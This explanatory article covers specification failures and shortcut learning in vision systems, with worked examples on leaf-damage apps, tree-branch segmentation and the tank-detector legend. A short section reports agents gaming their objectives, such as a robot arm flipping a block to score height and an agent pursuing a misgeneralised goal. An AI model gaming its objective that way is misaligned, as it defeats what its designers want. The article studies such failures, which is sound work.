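# Specification failures in image-processing pipelines: how vision systems meet their stated objective by unintended means

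## What an image model is asked to do and what its designer wants

A specification failure occurs when a system satisfies the objective its designers gave it but does not do what they wanted. In image processing, the objective may be a brightness threshold, an error score over labelled photographs, or a grade from a second program that inspects the output. The designers' goal is usually harder to express mathematically. They may want to know how much of a leaf an insect has eaten, or whether a patient has pneumonia. A specification failure can occur without any error in the code, and the tests engineers normally run may not reveal it.

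The *stated objective* is the quantity that engineers build or train a system to optimise. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish three levels: an "ideal specification" that would match the designer's wishes completely, a "design specification" that goes into the system, and a "revealed specification", which is the behaviour people observe once the system is in use. In image classification, the design specification amounts to making as few mistakes as possible on a given set of labelled images. This is a *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for labelling any image correctly. Rudner and Toner count image classification among the tasks where a good-enough proxy is relatively easy to find. That is often true, but the labelled set can differ from other images in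 ways nobody thought to check.

### Rules from a programmer and rules from examples

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, and the programmer of a hand-built pipeline writes its objective as rules about those numbers. Suppose a programmer wants the total area of some coins on a white tray, and decides that every pixel darker than 100, on a scale from 0 to 255, belongs to a coin. Engineers call this sorting of pixels into classes *segmentation*. The program counts the coin pixels and multiplies by the area each one covers. If a coin casts a shadow darker than 100, the program counts the shadow as part of the coin and overstates the area, even though it has applied the threshold correctly. Anyone who reads the code can find the cause.

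Many visual tasks defeat this approach because nobody can write the rules. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Learning* describes machine learning as an algorithm that outputs algorithms: the designer supplies examples, and a search procedure finds a function that fits them. For an image classifier the examples are pairs, each a picture x with its label y. The function f is usually a neural network, a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers called weights. A *loss* ℓ measures how far the network's output for a picture lies from the label, and training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all n examples small:

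(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. Minimising the error rate directly is computationally intractable, so engineers commonly use the cross-entropy loss instead, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label. If the network assigns "guitarfish" a probability of 40% for a photograph of a guitarfish, the loss is −log 0.4, or about 0.92. At 99%, the loss would be about 0.01.

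The designer's interest in fish enters this formula only through the labels and the choice of pictures. Two functions that produce the same outputs on those pictures get the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. A *cue* is any property of an image that helps to predict the label or to raise whatever score is in use. The outline of a cow and the grass under it are both cues for "cow".

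### What a held-out test can and cannot detect

The n examples are a sample, and the designer hopes for good results on pictures outside it. The *training distribution*, P, is the kind of images, with all their accidental regularities, from which the training set came. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write the quantity that training approximately minimises as an average over that distribution:

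R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for pairs (x, y) drawn from P

The E stands for the expected value, the average over everything P could produce, so rare pictures have little influence on it. If one photograph in a hundred shows a cow away from grass, getting every such photograph wrong adds only one percentage point to a rule's error rate.

A network with enough weights can memorise its training images, so engineers hold some images back and measure accuracy on those. This *held-out test set* usually comes from the same source as the training images, most often through a random split of a single collection. Accuracy on this set estimates R(f), and D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from P. The guarantee is useful because a network that has only memorised its training images will fail the test.

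A held-out test set does not protect against a rule that identifies cows by the grass around them. If grass appears with cows in 95% of the training photographs, it will appear with them in about 95% of the held-out photographs too, because both sets were drawn from the same collection. The rule therefore scores about as well on both sets. A larger test set would only measure the same average more precisely.

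*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that the random split also discards information. The American standards agency NIST collected its handwritten digits from different writers under different conditions. The popular MNIST version mixes the writers so that the training and test sets resemble each other, but this removes the record of which patterns change from writer to writer.

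*Distribution shift* is a difference between the images a system is trained on and those it receives in use. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured its effect in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, using pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on other days and at nine new locations in the same region. With empty frames removed, the error rate was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. Testing only at the familiar locations would have understated the error rate at the new ones by more than half. Scenery probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because error still more than doubled, from 8.14% to 19.56%, when the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal.

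*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect better with a controlled experiment. The team recompressed the training images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so that each category tended to have its own JPEG compression setting. They varied the strength of that link and trained a network on each version. As the link grew stronger, accuracy rose on test images that carried the same link. On the original test images, accuracy held steady while the link was weak and then fell. When test images come from the same source as the training images and share an unwanted cue, measured accuracy can therefore rise while the network gets worse at recognising what is in the picture.

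Such tests are still useful. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split into training and test data as the trick that machine learning depends on, but also reports critics' complaint that researchers end up with models that exploit artefacts in the data. Another account of the work, under the same title, reports that model rankings largely carry over between datasets, although accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. The rankings largely held even on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. However, the ImageNot comparison trained every network design from scratch on the new images, so it shows which designs learn well but not whether a particular trained network depends on cues such as grass.

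### Four nested sets of rules

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) treats any trained model as a decision rule, a mapping from pictures to answers, and sorts the possible rules into four sets, each lying inside the one before. It illustrates these sets with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right.

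- **All possible rules.** Most are useless. "Answer *star* if the picture contains a white pixel" fails even on the training pictures, because the moons are white too.
- **Rules that fit the training images.** Some of these work only on the pictures used in training and break down on new pictures from the same source, a fault known as overfitting.
- **Rules that also pass the usual held-out test.** At least three very different rules get this far: judging by shape, counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), and looking at position.
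- **The intended rule.** Here it is shape, which goes on working when someone moves the objects or changes their size.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on an unintended cue. It passes a held-out test on data like the training data, but fails when the cue no longer predicts the label. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network on pictures of stars and moons, and it easily classified new pictures of the same kind. The network had been relying on position, so its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the label.

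They note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, would have prevented it from taking this shortcut, so the outcome depends on the learner as well as on the pictures. They also acknowledge that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging. People find shape the natural way to tell a star from a moon, but nothing in the training set favours it over position. The designer usually can't fix this by writing the intended rule into the loss, because for complex problems nobody knows how to formalise that rule, which is why the model was trained on examples in the first place.

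### Cows and camels, with numbers

The map shows that a shortcut can pass the test, but not why training would arrive at the shortcut rather than the intended rule. A small calculation with invented numbers helps explain this. It uses a thought experiment from Arjovsky and colleagues, in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, 950 show the animal on its usual ground. A rule that labels grass "cow" and sand "camel" is right for those 950. A rule based on the animal itself is right for 930, because in the other 70 the animal is far away, half hidden or badly lit. If every mistake counts equally, minimising error selects the ground rule, which is the correct answer to the stated objective. A held-out set from the same source would give roughly the same accuracy for each rule,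 so a designer who compared them on it would also pick the ground rule.

Now change the photographs, assuming that the animals are as easy to see as before:

| Test photographs | Rule that reads the ground | Rule that reads the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training set | 95% | 93% |
| Ground and animal unrelated | 50% | 93% |
| Every cow on sand, every camel on grass | 0% | 93% |

The last row is a *cue-conflict test*, which uses images where the intended and unintended cues point to different answers. It separates the two rules most clearly, but researchers can build it only if they already suspect that the model relies on the ground. Those who don't yet suspect a particular cue often start with an *attribution map*, a picture of how much each pixel contributed to a model's output according to a particular method of calculation.

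The margin between the two rules can be narrow. If a share s of the photographs show the usual ground, the ground rule has an error of 1 − s, so it beats the animal rule whenever s is above 0.93. Replacing 21 of the ordinary photographs with unusual ones would lower s to 0.929 and reverse the choice. Changing the loss to count each mistake on an unusual photograph twice would also reverse it, because the ground rule's total would rise from 50 to 100 and the animal rule's only from 70 to about 74. To make either change, the designer must know which photographs are unusual, and so must already have noticed the ground.

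Arjovsky and colleagues use data from several sources. If cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass varies by country, and a training method can penalise a model for relying on it.

Real networks can combine both cues, so the unintended one need not fully determine the output. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cases like the cows, where the shortcut scores better on the training distribution, from cases like the stars and moons, where several rules tie. In a tie, the held-out score gives no reason to prefer any of the rules, and incidental choices determine which one the network learns. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks identical except for the random numbers used in training could score alike on the usual test and behave very differently on more demanding tests. Where the rules tie, steering training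 towards the intended one need not reduce accuracy on the usual test. With the cows, it lowers accuracy by two points, and a team that judges its work by that test will see the repair as a step backwards.

### Two names from research on AI agents

Researchers who study agents, systems that act and receive rewards, have two terms for related faults. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, in *Specification gaming* (2020), define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm rewarded for the height of a red block's bottom face flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Shah, Varma and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), use goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement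 Learning* (2021), a game-playing agent that had always found its coin at the end of the level ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that one system can show both faults, and researchers disagree about which image-processing failures should be called specification gaming.

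## Leaf measurement: when a hole counts as background

Ecologists, plant breeders and farmers often want to know how much of a leaf insects have eaten, which ecologists call herbivory. One traditional method is to lay the leaf on squared paper and count squares, which takes 20 to 30 minutes a leaf according to *BioLeaf* (Machado, Orue and colleagues, 2016). Estimating by eye is quicker but less accurate. In *Precision and Efficiency of Digital Image Analysis to Measure Herbivory* (Sauceda-Acosta, Sauceda-Acosta and colleagues, 2024), six people overestimated the loss from damaged soybean leaflets, although a reference scale improved their estimates.

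Phone apps can measure leaf damage from a photograph using a few hand-coded rules. One is LeafByte, a free iPhone app that Getman-Pickering and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name. Its steps are simple enough to check with arithmetic, and the first can fully meet its objective while missing all the damage.

### From photograph to leaf area

The user lays the leaf on white paper, inside a square marked by four black dots, and photographs it. As in the coin example, the app sorts pixels by a brightness threshold. Darker pixels become foreground, which should mean the leaf and the dots, and brighter pixels become background. The white paper makes this step easy, although plant-disease classifiers, which learn from examples, can learn to use a uniform backdrop as a cue.

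The app then groups the foreground pixels into objects by *connected-component labelling*. Two foreground pixels belong to the same object if a chain of neighbouring foreground pixels joins them. LeafByte treats the largest object as the leaf and the next four largest as the dots, and the user can correct this if the picture contains something else.

The four dots give the app a scale and let it correct for a tilted phone. An early version used a single line of known length, as people often do with ImageJ, the standard image-analysis program in this field. A line gives the scale in only one direction. If the phone tilts by 30 degrees, the leaf shrinks in one direction to about 87% of its true size (ignoring perspective). A line perpendicular to that direction keeps its length, so the app would report an area about 13% too small. A line parallel to it shrinks too, and the reported area would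 be about 15% too large. With four dots, the app can compute the transformation that turns the distorted figure back into a square and apply it to the whole picture. Getman-Pickering and colleagues compared the two scales on 46 leaves photographed at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. Tilts above 15 degrees caused large errors, and the four dots reduced them.

After straightening the picture, LeafByte runs connected-component labelling again, this time on the background pixels. It counts any patch of background that the leaf completely surrounds as a hole. If insects have also eaten the edge, the user draws the missing margin with a finger. The app calculates the percentage eaten by dividing the number of hole pixels by the total number of leaf and hole pixels. It uses the known distance between the dots to convert pixels into real units.

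### What Otsu's method optimises

LeafByte chooses its threshold by a method that Nobuyuki Otsu published in 1979. For a candidate threshold t, let w0(t) be the share of pixels on the dark side and w1(t) the share on the bright side, and let μ0(t) and μ1(t) be the mean brightness of each side. The method tries every t and keeps the one that maximises

w0(t) · w1(t) · (μ0(t) − μ1(t))²

The squared difference is large when the two sides differ clearly in brightness. The product of the shares is largest when the sides are equal in size, so it counts against a threshold that splits off only a few unusually dark pixels.

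BioLeaf, a similar app for Android phones, uses the same method. Machado and colleagues write the criterion as w0(μ0 − μT)² + w1(μ1 − μT)², where μT is the mean brightness of the whole image. This equals w0w1(μ0 − μ1)². Since μT = w0μ0 + w1μ1, the distance from μ0 to μT is w1 times the distance between the two group means, and the distance from μ1 to μT is w0 times it. Substituting these gives w0w1(w1 + w0)(μ0 − μ1)², and the shares w0 and w1 add up to 1. This criterion is the variance between the two groups of pixels. An image's total variance is fixed, so maximizing the variance between the groups also minimizes the variance within them.

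The formula uses only the histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness. It has no term for position or shape, so shuffling the photograph's pixels at random would not change the threshold. For the same reason, the method cannot distinguish a leaf from anything else of the same brightness.

Suppose a leaf covered 400,000 pixels before insects ate 60,000 pixels from its interior and 40,000 from its edge, leaving 300,000 pixels of tissue. The whole photograph has a million pixels, the tissue has a brightness of 60 and the paper 220, and the dots are small enough to ignore. Any threshold between 60 and 220 separates tissue from paper, with a score of 0.3 × 0.7 × 160², or 5,376.

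The paper inside a hole is as bright as the paper around the leaf, so no threshold can separate them. Even if one could, the stated objective, Otsu's criterion, would favor classifying the holes as background. Adding the 60,000 hole pixels to the dark side raises its mean brightness to about 87 and lowers the score to 4,096. Adding the 40,000 pixels at the edge as well recovers the original leaf exactly, which is the result the ecologist wants, but it gives the lowest score of the three classifications, 3,456.

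Choosing the threshold automatically doesn't prevent the shadow error from the coin example. Suppose a shadow with a brightness of 120 falls on 50,000 pixels of the paper beside the leaf. Otsu's method chooses a threshold above 120, which counts the shadow as leaf, because it scores about 5,217, compared with about 4,907 for a threshold that leaves the shadow out. The measured leaf area then grows by a sixth. Ruffled leaves and badly lit photographs cause this kind of error. BioLeaf reduces the effect of uneven light by working in a colour space that separates lightness from colour, and both apps let the user adjust the threshold by hand.

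### Inner holes and bites at the edge

The second round of labelling supplies part of what the threshold leaves out, and the user's drawing supplies the rest:

| Steps applied | Original leaf area, in pixels | Area eaten, in pixels | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | 300,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Threshold and enclosed holes | 360,000 | 60,000 | 16.7% |
| Threshold, enclosed holes and redrawn margin | 400,000 | 100,000 | 25% |

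The rule for holes works only when leaf tissue surrounds the hole, because the paper showing through then forms a separate group of background pixels. A bite at the edge opens onto the paper around the leaf, so the labelling step puts both in one group. Better labelling can't solve this, because a bitten leaf and an intact one can have the same outline. An oak leaf, for example, has deep bays between its lobes, and an insect could in principle bite an unlobed leaf into the same shape. Any rule that takes only the pattern of foreground and background as input must give the same answer for both. To distinguish them, a program needs information about the leaf's shape before any damage.

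Under the enclosure rule, measured damage can fall after an insect eats more of the leaf. Suppose one of the inner holes covers 20,000 pixels and lies close to the margin, and a caterpillar eats through the last thin strip of tissue between them. The hole is now open to the outside, so LeafByte would count only the other 40,000 pixels of holes, in a leaf of 340,000 pixels. The reported damage would fall from 16.7% to 11.8% until the user redrew the edge. The rule also overstates damage in plants whose leaves have natural holes, such as the Swiss cheese plant, because a program that looks for enclosed background would count those holes as eaten.

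Both apps leave the missing edge to a person. LeafByte's users draw it freehand, as the App Store's *LeafByte* page describes. BioLeaf's users touch three points, B0, B1 and B2, and the app draws a smooth curve from them:

B(t) = (1 − t)²·B0 + 2t(1 − t)·B1 + t²·B2, for t from 0 to 1

The formula gives B0 at t = 0 and B2 at t = 1, so the user places those two points where the surviving margin breaks off on either side of the bite. The middle point pulls the curve outwards without lying on it. Machado and colleagues say this step is needed because segmentation can't distinguish background from leaf when insects have damaged the border. The result then depends on the user's judgement. If the user drew the example leaf's margin too far in and recovered only 30,000 of the 40,000 missing edge pixels, the estimate would be 23.1% instead of 25%.

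Hole-filling, a common clean-up step after thresholding, can also undo the work on inner holes. It reclassifies any background pixel as foreground if it has no path through the background to the border of the picture. This is useful when glare on a shiny object leaves bright specks that the threshold wrongly removes. On the example leaf, hole-filling would produce a solid leaf of 360,000 pixels with no damage. That result is fine for measuring the original area of a leaf with intact edges, but it removes the holes that a herbivory study needs to measure.

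Filters that delete small groups of pixels carry a similar risk. BioLeaf uses one to remove sand grains and scraps of leaf. The same filter applied to patches of background would delete the pinholes that small insects make. A programmer can avoid both problems by counting the holes before cleaning up the image, but must first recognise that the program needs to measure them.

### Tests on printed shapes and real leaves

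Getman-Pickering and colleagues first tested LeafByte on 16 printed black rectangles containing white holes, all of known size, and measured the same rectangles with ImageJ. LeafByte's measurements differed from the true areas by 1.3% on average and ImageJ's by 3.2%, and neither program's error was statistically significant. The result supports LeafByte's threshold, hole count and scale. But black ink on white paper is close to ideal for Otsu's method, and the rectangles had complete edges, so they couldn't be used to test the redrawing of margins.

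For the second test, the team collected 67 leaves from 14 plant species at Cornell University. They removed up to half of each undamaged leaf with hole punches and razor blades. Afterwards, 36 leaves had damage at the margin and 22 had damage only inside. At least two researchers analysed each photograph in each of LeafByte, BioLeaf and ImageJ. The team also estimated the loss by eye and with a grid.

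LeafByte's leaf areas were on average 2% lower than ImageJ's. The team found no significant difference between the two programs in the area eaten, or between LeafByte, BioLeaf and ImageJ in the percentage eaten. The grid gave too low a figure for leaves with many holes. Estimates by eye were too high, even when the researchers left out the leaves with the lightest damage, which they had rounded up to 5%. ImageJ took twice as long as LeafByte. BioLeaf was 40% faster than LeafByte, but it gives only the percentage eaten.

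Damage at the margin slowed all three programs but had no significant effect on their accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the test on real leaves compared the methods with each other, not with a known original area. With any of the programs, the user has to estimate where a missing margin was. Two programs can therefore agree on a bitten leaf because their users made similar estimates, even if both are wrong.

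The tests of BioLeaf have the same limitation. Machado and colleagues compared the app with square-counting on soybean leaves. The two methods differed by at most 1.24 cm² for leaves with only inner holes and 1.60 cm² for leaves with damaged borders. For the damaged borders, a specialist had placed the points for each curve. Processing took less than a second for inner holes and 10 to 25 seconds when someone had to rebuild the border.

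### Learned guesses about the whole leaf

Drawing margins by hand is manageable for 67 leaves but not for a survey of many thousands. *Deep learning-based methods for automatic estimation of leaf herbivore damage* (Wang et al., 2024) instead uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other, in which one produces images and the other tries to distinguish them from real ones. The first network takes an image of a damaged leaf and produces one of the intact leaf. Ordinary image processing then measures the difference between the two. Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real damage. They reported that the reconstructed leaves were 98.8% similar to the true ones and that the damage estimates had an average error of 1.6%.

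The error in the damage estimate is more informative than the similarity score, because most of a damaged leaf is still there and a program can score well on similarity by copying it. The Dice score, a common measure of similarity, is twice the overlap between two shapes divided by the sum of their areas. A program that returned the example leaf's surviving 300,000 pixels without any repair would have a Dice score of 600,000/700,000, or 85.7%. For a leaf that had lost only 5% of its area, the same program would score 97.4%.

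Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foreseeing the Invisible*, addressed this problem in the training objective. Their network, AmodalDINO, predicts the complete outline of a fossil leaf from a photograph in which part of the leaf is covered by rock or has broken off. They noticed that a model could score well by reproducing only the visible part, so they gave errors in the hidden part three times the usual weight. They also penalised extending the leaf beyond its true margin more heavily than leaving out leaf tissue. No large collection of real fossils comes with known complete outlines, so the team projected 160 intact leaves onto computer-generated stones and broke them artificially, producing 11,000 images with exact known outlines. On 1,000 of these images held out from training, the predicted outlines had a Dice score of 95.0%.

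That score applies to synthetic fossils. All the images come from the same 160 leaves, so the test may include shapes that the network had already trained on in other poses. The team also ran the network on photographs of nine real fossils. The outlines looked plausible, but nobody knows the true outlines, and Yue and colleagues treat these results as qualitative.

The network's mistakes show how it has learned to complete a leaf. When the team froze the pretrained part of the model and trained only the rest, it still completed every leaf, but with a smooth, rounded outline that left out the lobes. Training the whole model to predict the veins as well as the outline produced shapes that followed the individual leaf. Even then, the output format allowed only one leaf per picture, and the network merged two fossil leaves that overlapped on one slab into a single oversized leaf.

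Unlike the enclosure rule, a learned repair uses information about what leaves usually look like, but its errors are harder to foresee than a written rule's. A network trained on leaves with smooth margins might fill in a natural notch and report it as damage. A survey that included species outside the training set would need its own check against leaves photographed before and after damage.

### The opposite error: filled gaps between branches

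It is useful to count an enclosed gap in a leaf as part of the original leaf, but a gap in a tree should often count as background. *Where to Perch in a Tree* (Dunnett, Bottomley and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to help a drone choose a branch to grip. The program starts from a mask, an image that marks each pixel as tree or background. It thins the mask to a skeleton one pixel wide, then measures the width, slope and curvature of each branch.

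To produce the masks, they trained YOLOv11, a ready-made model from Ultralytics, on photographs of street trees. Where branches crossed and formed closed loops, the model marked the gap inside the loop as tree. The program calculates a branch's width from the distance between the branch's skeleton and the nearest background pixel, so a filled loop would look like one thick limb, even though there is nothing in the middle to grip.

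The team couldn't fix the fault, so they used the masks supplied with the photographs in place of a working model's output. Their success rate of 76% on 22 test images therefore measures how well the program chooses a branch when the mask is correct.

The file format is a plausible cause of filled gaps. The photographs came with masks that record every pixel, but YOLOv11 trains on outlines, each stored as a list of corner points. Ultralytics' *Instance Segmentation Datasets Overview* specifies one outline per object and has no separate way to record a hole. In the comments below it, an Ultralytics developer explains that the software would read a hole entered on its own line of the label file as a second object. The user instead has to join the inner boundary to the outer one with a thin bridge, so that they form a single outline. If someone converted the tree masks by keeping only the outer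 outlines, the training data would label every enclosed gap as tree, and a model that filled the gaps would be reproducing its labels correctly.

Dunnett and colleagues had tried to prevent this problem, however. They cut a small break in the mask at the thinnest point between a gap and the outside, which opened the loop so that one outline could describe the true shape. The model still filled the gaps, so the format alone doesn't explain the result unless the workaround failed somewhere between the file and the training step.

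Ultralytics' published code suggests one way that could happen. It draws the outline as a filled shape at full size and can then shrink the resulting mask. Shrinking might close the thin break, which would do no harm because the gap behind it would still be background, but it could also erase small gaps. The street-tree photographs are about 4,000 pixels high, so a gap 40 pixels wide would be about 6 pixels wide in an image reduced to 640 pixels, a size used in Ultralytics' own examples. If the software then shrank the mask by a further factor of four, the gap would be less than two pixels wide. Large gaps should survive. Dunnett and colleagues don't report testing for this loss.

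*Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning for Tree Branch Segmentation* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used photographs from the same street-tree collection, with masks that label every pixel. The study trained 22 combinations of network parts and scored them by intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true masks overlap divided by the total area they cover. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a network called U-Net++ reached 85.8% on test images. Filling large gaps would have lowered that score, so the task is possible with these photographs. The same network scored only 69.6% at 256 by 256 pixels.

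This is only indirect evidence against the outline format, because Lin and colleagues also used different models and did not measure gaps specifically. A high overlap can also hide structural errors. For U-Net++ at the highest resolution, 18.4% of the separate pieces in the true masks had a matching piece in the prediction.

A system may leave holes out even when its output format can record them. In *LLMSeg*, Hamdi (2026) had a general-purpose AI model segment pictures by drawing curves around objects. An option let the model describe an object's separate parts and draw further loops for its holes, which the program subtracted. On one benchmark the average score was 72.6 with the option and 74.7 without it, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. On another, which Hamdi ran once, the scores were 77.3 and 79.8. Hamdi left the option off in the main experiments. Most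 benchmark objects have few holes, and small gaps contribute few pixels to an overlap score, so a designer who follows the score has little reason to get them right. Similarly, a training loss averaged over pixels changes little if the model fills a few narrow gaps.

Dunnett and colleagues blame the choice of model and recommend networks built specifically for segmentation, such as U-Net. The evidence doesn't show whether the model, the format or the loss of resolution caused most of the error. Inspecting the training masks after the software loaded them would show whether the gaps were still there. Ultralytics' *Semantic Segmentation Datasets Overview* now also describes models that accept pixel-by-pixel masks, so a team could train one of these twice on the same trees, once from outlines and once from full masks, and compare how many gaps it filled each time.

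## The tank detector: a legend, its reconstruction and the choice between two cues

If a program measures leaf area incorrectly, an ecologist can read its code and find the rule responsible. But a trained classifier's rule is spread across its weights, so its designers may not discover which cue it relies on until it fails. Teachers of machine learning have long illustrated this problem with a story about an army's tank detector.

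Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, including Neil Fraser's from 1998. In Fraser's version, the Pentagon wants a program that can spot tanks hiding behind trees. Researchers take 100 photographs of trees with tanks behind them and 100 of trees alone. They train a neural network on half of each group and find that it classifies the unseen half perfectly. The Pentagon then commissions new photographs, and the network does no better than chance. Eventually someone notices that all the original tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the colour of the sky.

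The story's reasoning is sound even if its events are invented. Like the held-out pictures of cows on grass, the locked-away photographs shared the unwanted cue with the training set.

### The search for a source

Branwen traced the story in print to 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in an article and called it a legend. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, repeated it in a book that year without calling it a legend. Later writers cited him, each other or no source at all.

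The versions also contradict one another. The tanks were photographed under clouds in Fraser's version and in sunshine in the Dreyfus article. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky blamed a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. In Blay Whitby's textbook, the cue is the angle of the shadows, because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer returned after lunch. Accounts differ on the decade, the nationality of the tanks and whether the fault was discovered within hours or only after the system was in use.

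Branwen did find real research on tank detection. In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford designed a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the sponsoring Army agency to classify the final reports. The system processed each picture with a Laplacian, which compares every pixel with its neighbours. A common form adds the four neighbouring pixels and subtracts four times the middle one. If the middle pixel is 100 and its neighbours are 100, 100, 100 and 60, the result is 360 − 400, or −40. Brightening the whole picture by 50 gives 560 − 600, which is still −40. The Laplacian would therefore have removed a uniform difference in brightness before classification. Branwen doubts that this system could have made the mistake in the story, although he finds the published description of its method hard to follow.

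The legend most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks. He had stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. Branwen suggests that listeners repeated the remark until people took Fredkin's suspicion for a finding. The Army had classified the work, so Kanal's team published nothing that might have corrected the story.

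Much of this is inference. Fredkin was recalling an event from fifty years earlier and did not name the speaker, and Branwen can't rule out a failure in some other secret project. But nobody has produced a report, a researcher's name or a date for the failure. Branwen concludes that it did not happen as told, and he also thinks the story exaggerates how much this kind of dataset bias matters.

### Rebuilding the detector

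Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, researchers at the company Aligned AI, later built the faulty detector on purpose. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation* describes how they collected images of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, then fine-tuned a CLIP model on them, continuing its training for the new task. CLIP models learn from pictures paired with captions. The one they used was a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and calculates how the patches relate to one another.

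Leask and colleagues show 30 of the training images in order of the model's certainty, with the tanks and forests perfectly separated. They then ran the model on unlabelled images in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked. In a random 30 of these, the tanks and forests were no longer separated, and images without a tank outnumbered images with one at the end where the tanks should have been.

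Branwen had argued that a modern network trained in the normal way would be very unlikely to fail like this. Engineers usually start from a network pretrained on a large collection, and they often brighten and darken images at random during training. Leask and colleagues did start from a pretrained network, but they don't say whether they varied the brightness. They identify brightness as the cue the model used, which is plausible because they built the link into the data. However, they report no accuracy figures and no test that changes only the brightness of an image.

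To repair the failure, Leask and colleagues kept the labels and looked for another rule that explains them. Their algorithm used the unlabelled images to produce a second classifier, then selected the images on which the two classifiers disagreed most. If one classifier relies on brightness and the other on tanks, those images should be a sunlit forest with no tank and a tank in poor light. A person can tell immediately from those two images which classifier does the intended job. The researchers report that the second classifier sorted the unlabelled images correctly.

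Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an earlier article that also uses the tank legend, explains why the usual way of choosing which images to show the user would fail. Many programs save labelling effort by requesting labels for cases near the boundary of their current rule. A program that had learned a brightness rule would therefore select moderately bright images. The user would see no tank in them and answer "no", and the program would refine its mistaken rule to accept only images in strong sunlight.

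One reader of the Aligned AI post asked for technical details, saying it was unclear what to take from the post without them. The reply was that the algorithm implemented the company's earlier ideas on "concept extrapolation" and that a forthcoming paper would give the details. The omission was serious because countless rules fit any set of labels, and most of them would mean nothing to a person. The post didn't explain how the algorithm found one that corresponded to tanks.

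### Training two rules to disagree

Other researchers had described a similar repair in full. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, presented a method called DivDis, which trains one network with two or more output layers, or heads. Every head must fit the labelled images. On unlabelled images from the new setting, an extra loss penalises any statistical dependence between the heads' answers. It measures this dependence by mutual information:

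I = Σ p(a, b) · log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

Here a and b are the predictions of two heads, and with two classes the sum runs over the four possible pairs. Suppose each head predicts "tank" for half the images. I is then 1 bit whether the heads always agree or always disagree, because in both cases one prediction determines the other. A head therefore can't reduce the loss by reversing the other's predictions, which would mean relying on the same cue. I falls to zero when each pair of predictions covers a quarter of the images. This would happen with a brightness rule and a tank rule if half the images were bright, half showed tanks, and brightness had nothing to do with tanks.

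A person then labels the images on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that best matches those labels. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, though in some experiments one was enough. When an unwanted cue predicted every label in the training data, DivDis with four labels from the new setting beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

DivDis works best when the two cues are unrelated in the new images, but they often will be related. Suppose only 10% of the images are sunlit forests or tanks in poor light. A correct brightness rule and a correct tank rule would then give the same answer on 90% of the images, and their mutual information would be about 0.53 bits. The loss would push the heads away from these two rules and towards a pair whose answers differed more often.

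Armstrong and Gorman later helped to develop ACE, a method that addresses this problem (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*). The user sets a minimum for the share of new images on which the two heads should disagree. ACE then trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the images where they already disagree most, and applies no pressure to disagree on the rest. With 1,000 images and a minimum of 10%, it would by default push one head towards "tank" and the other towards "no tank" on 50 images, and do the reverse on another 50.

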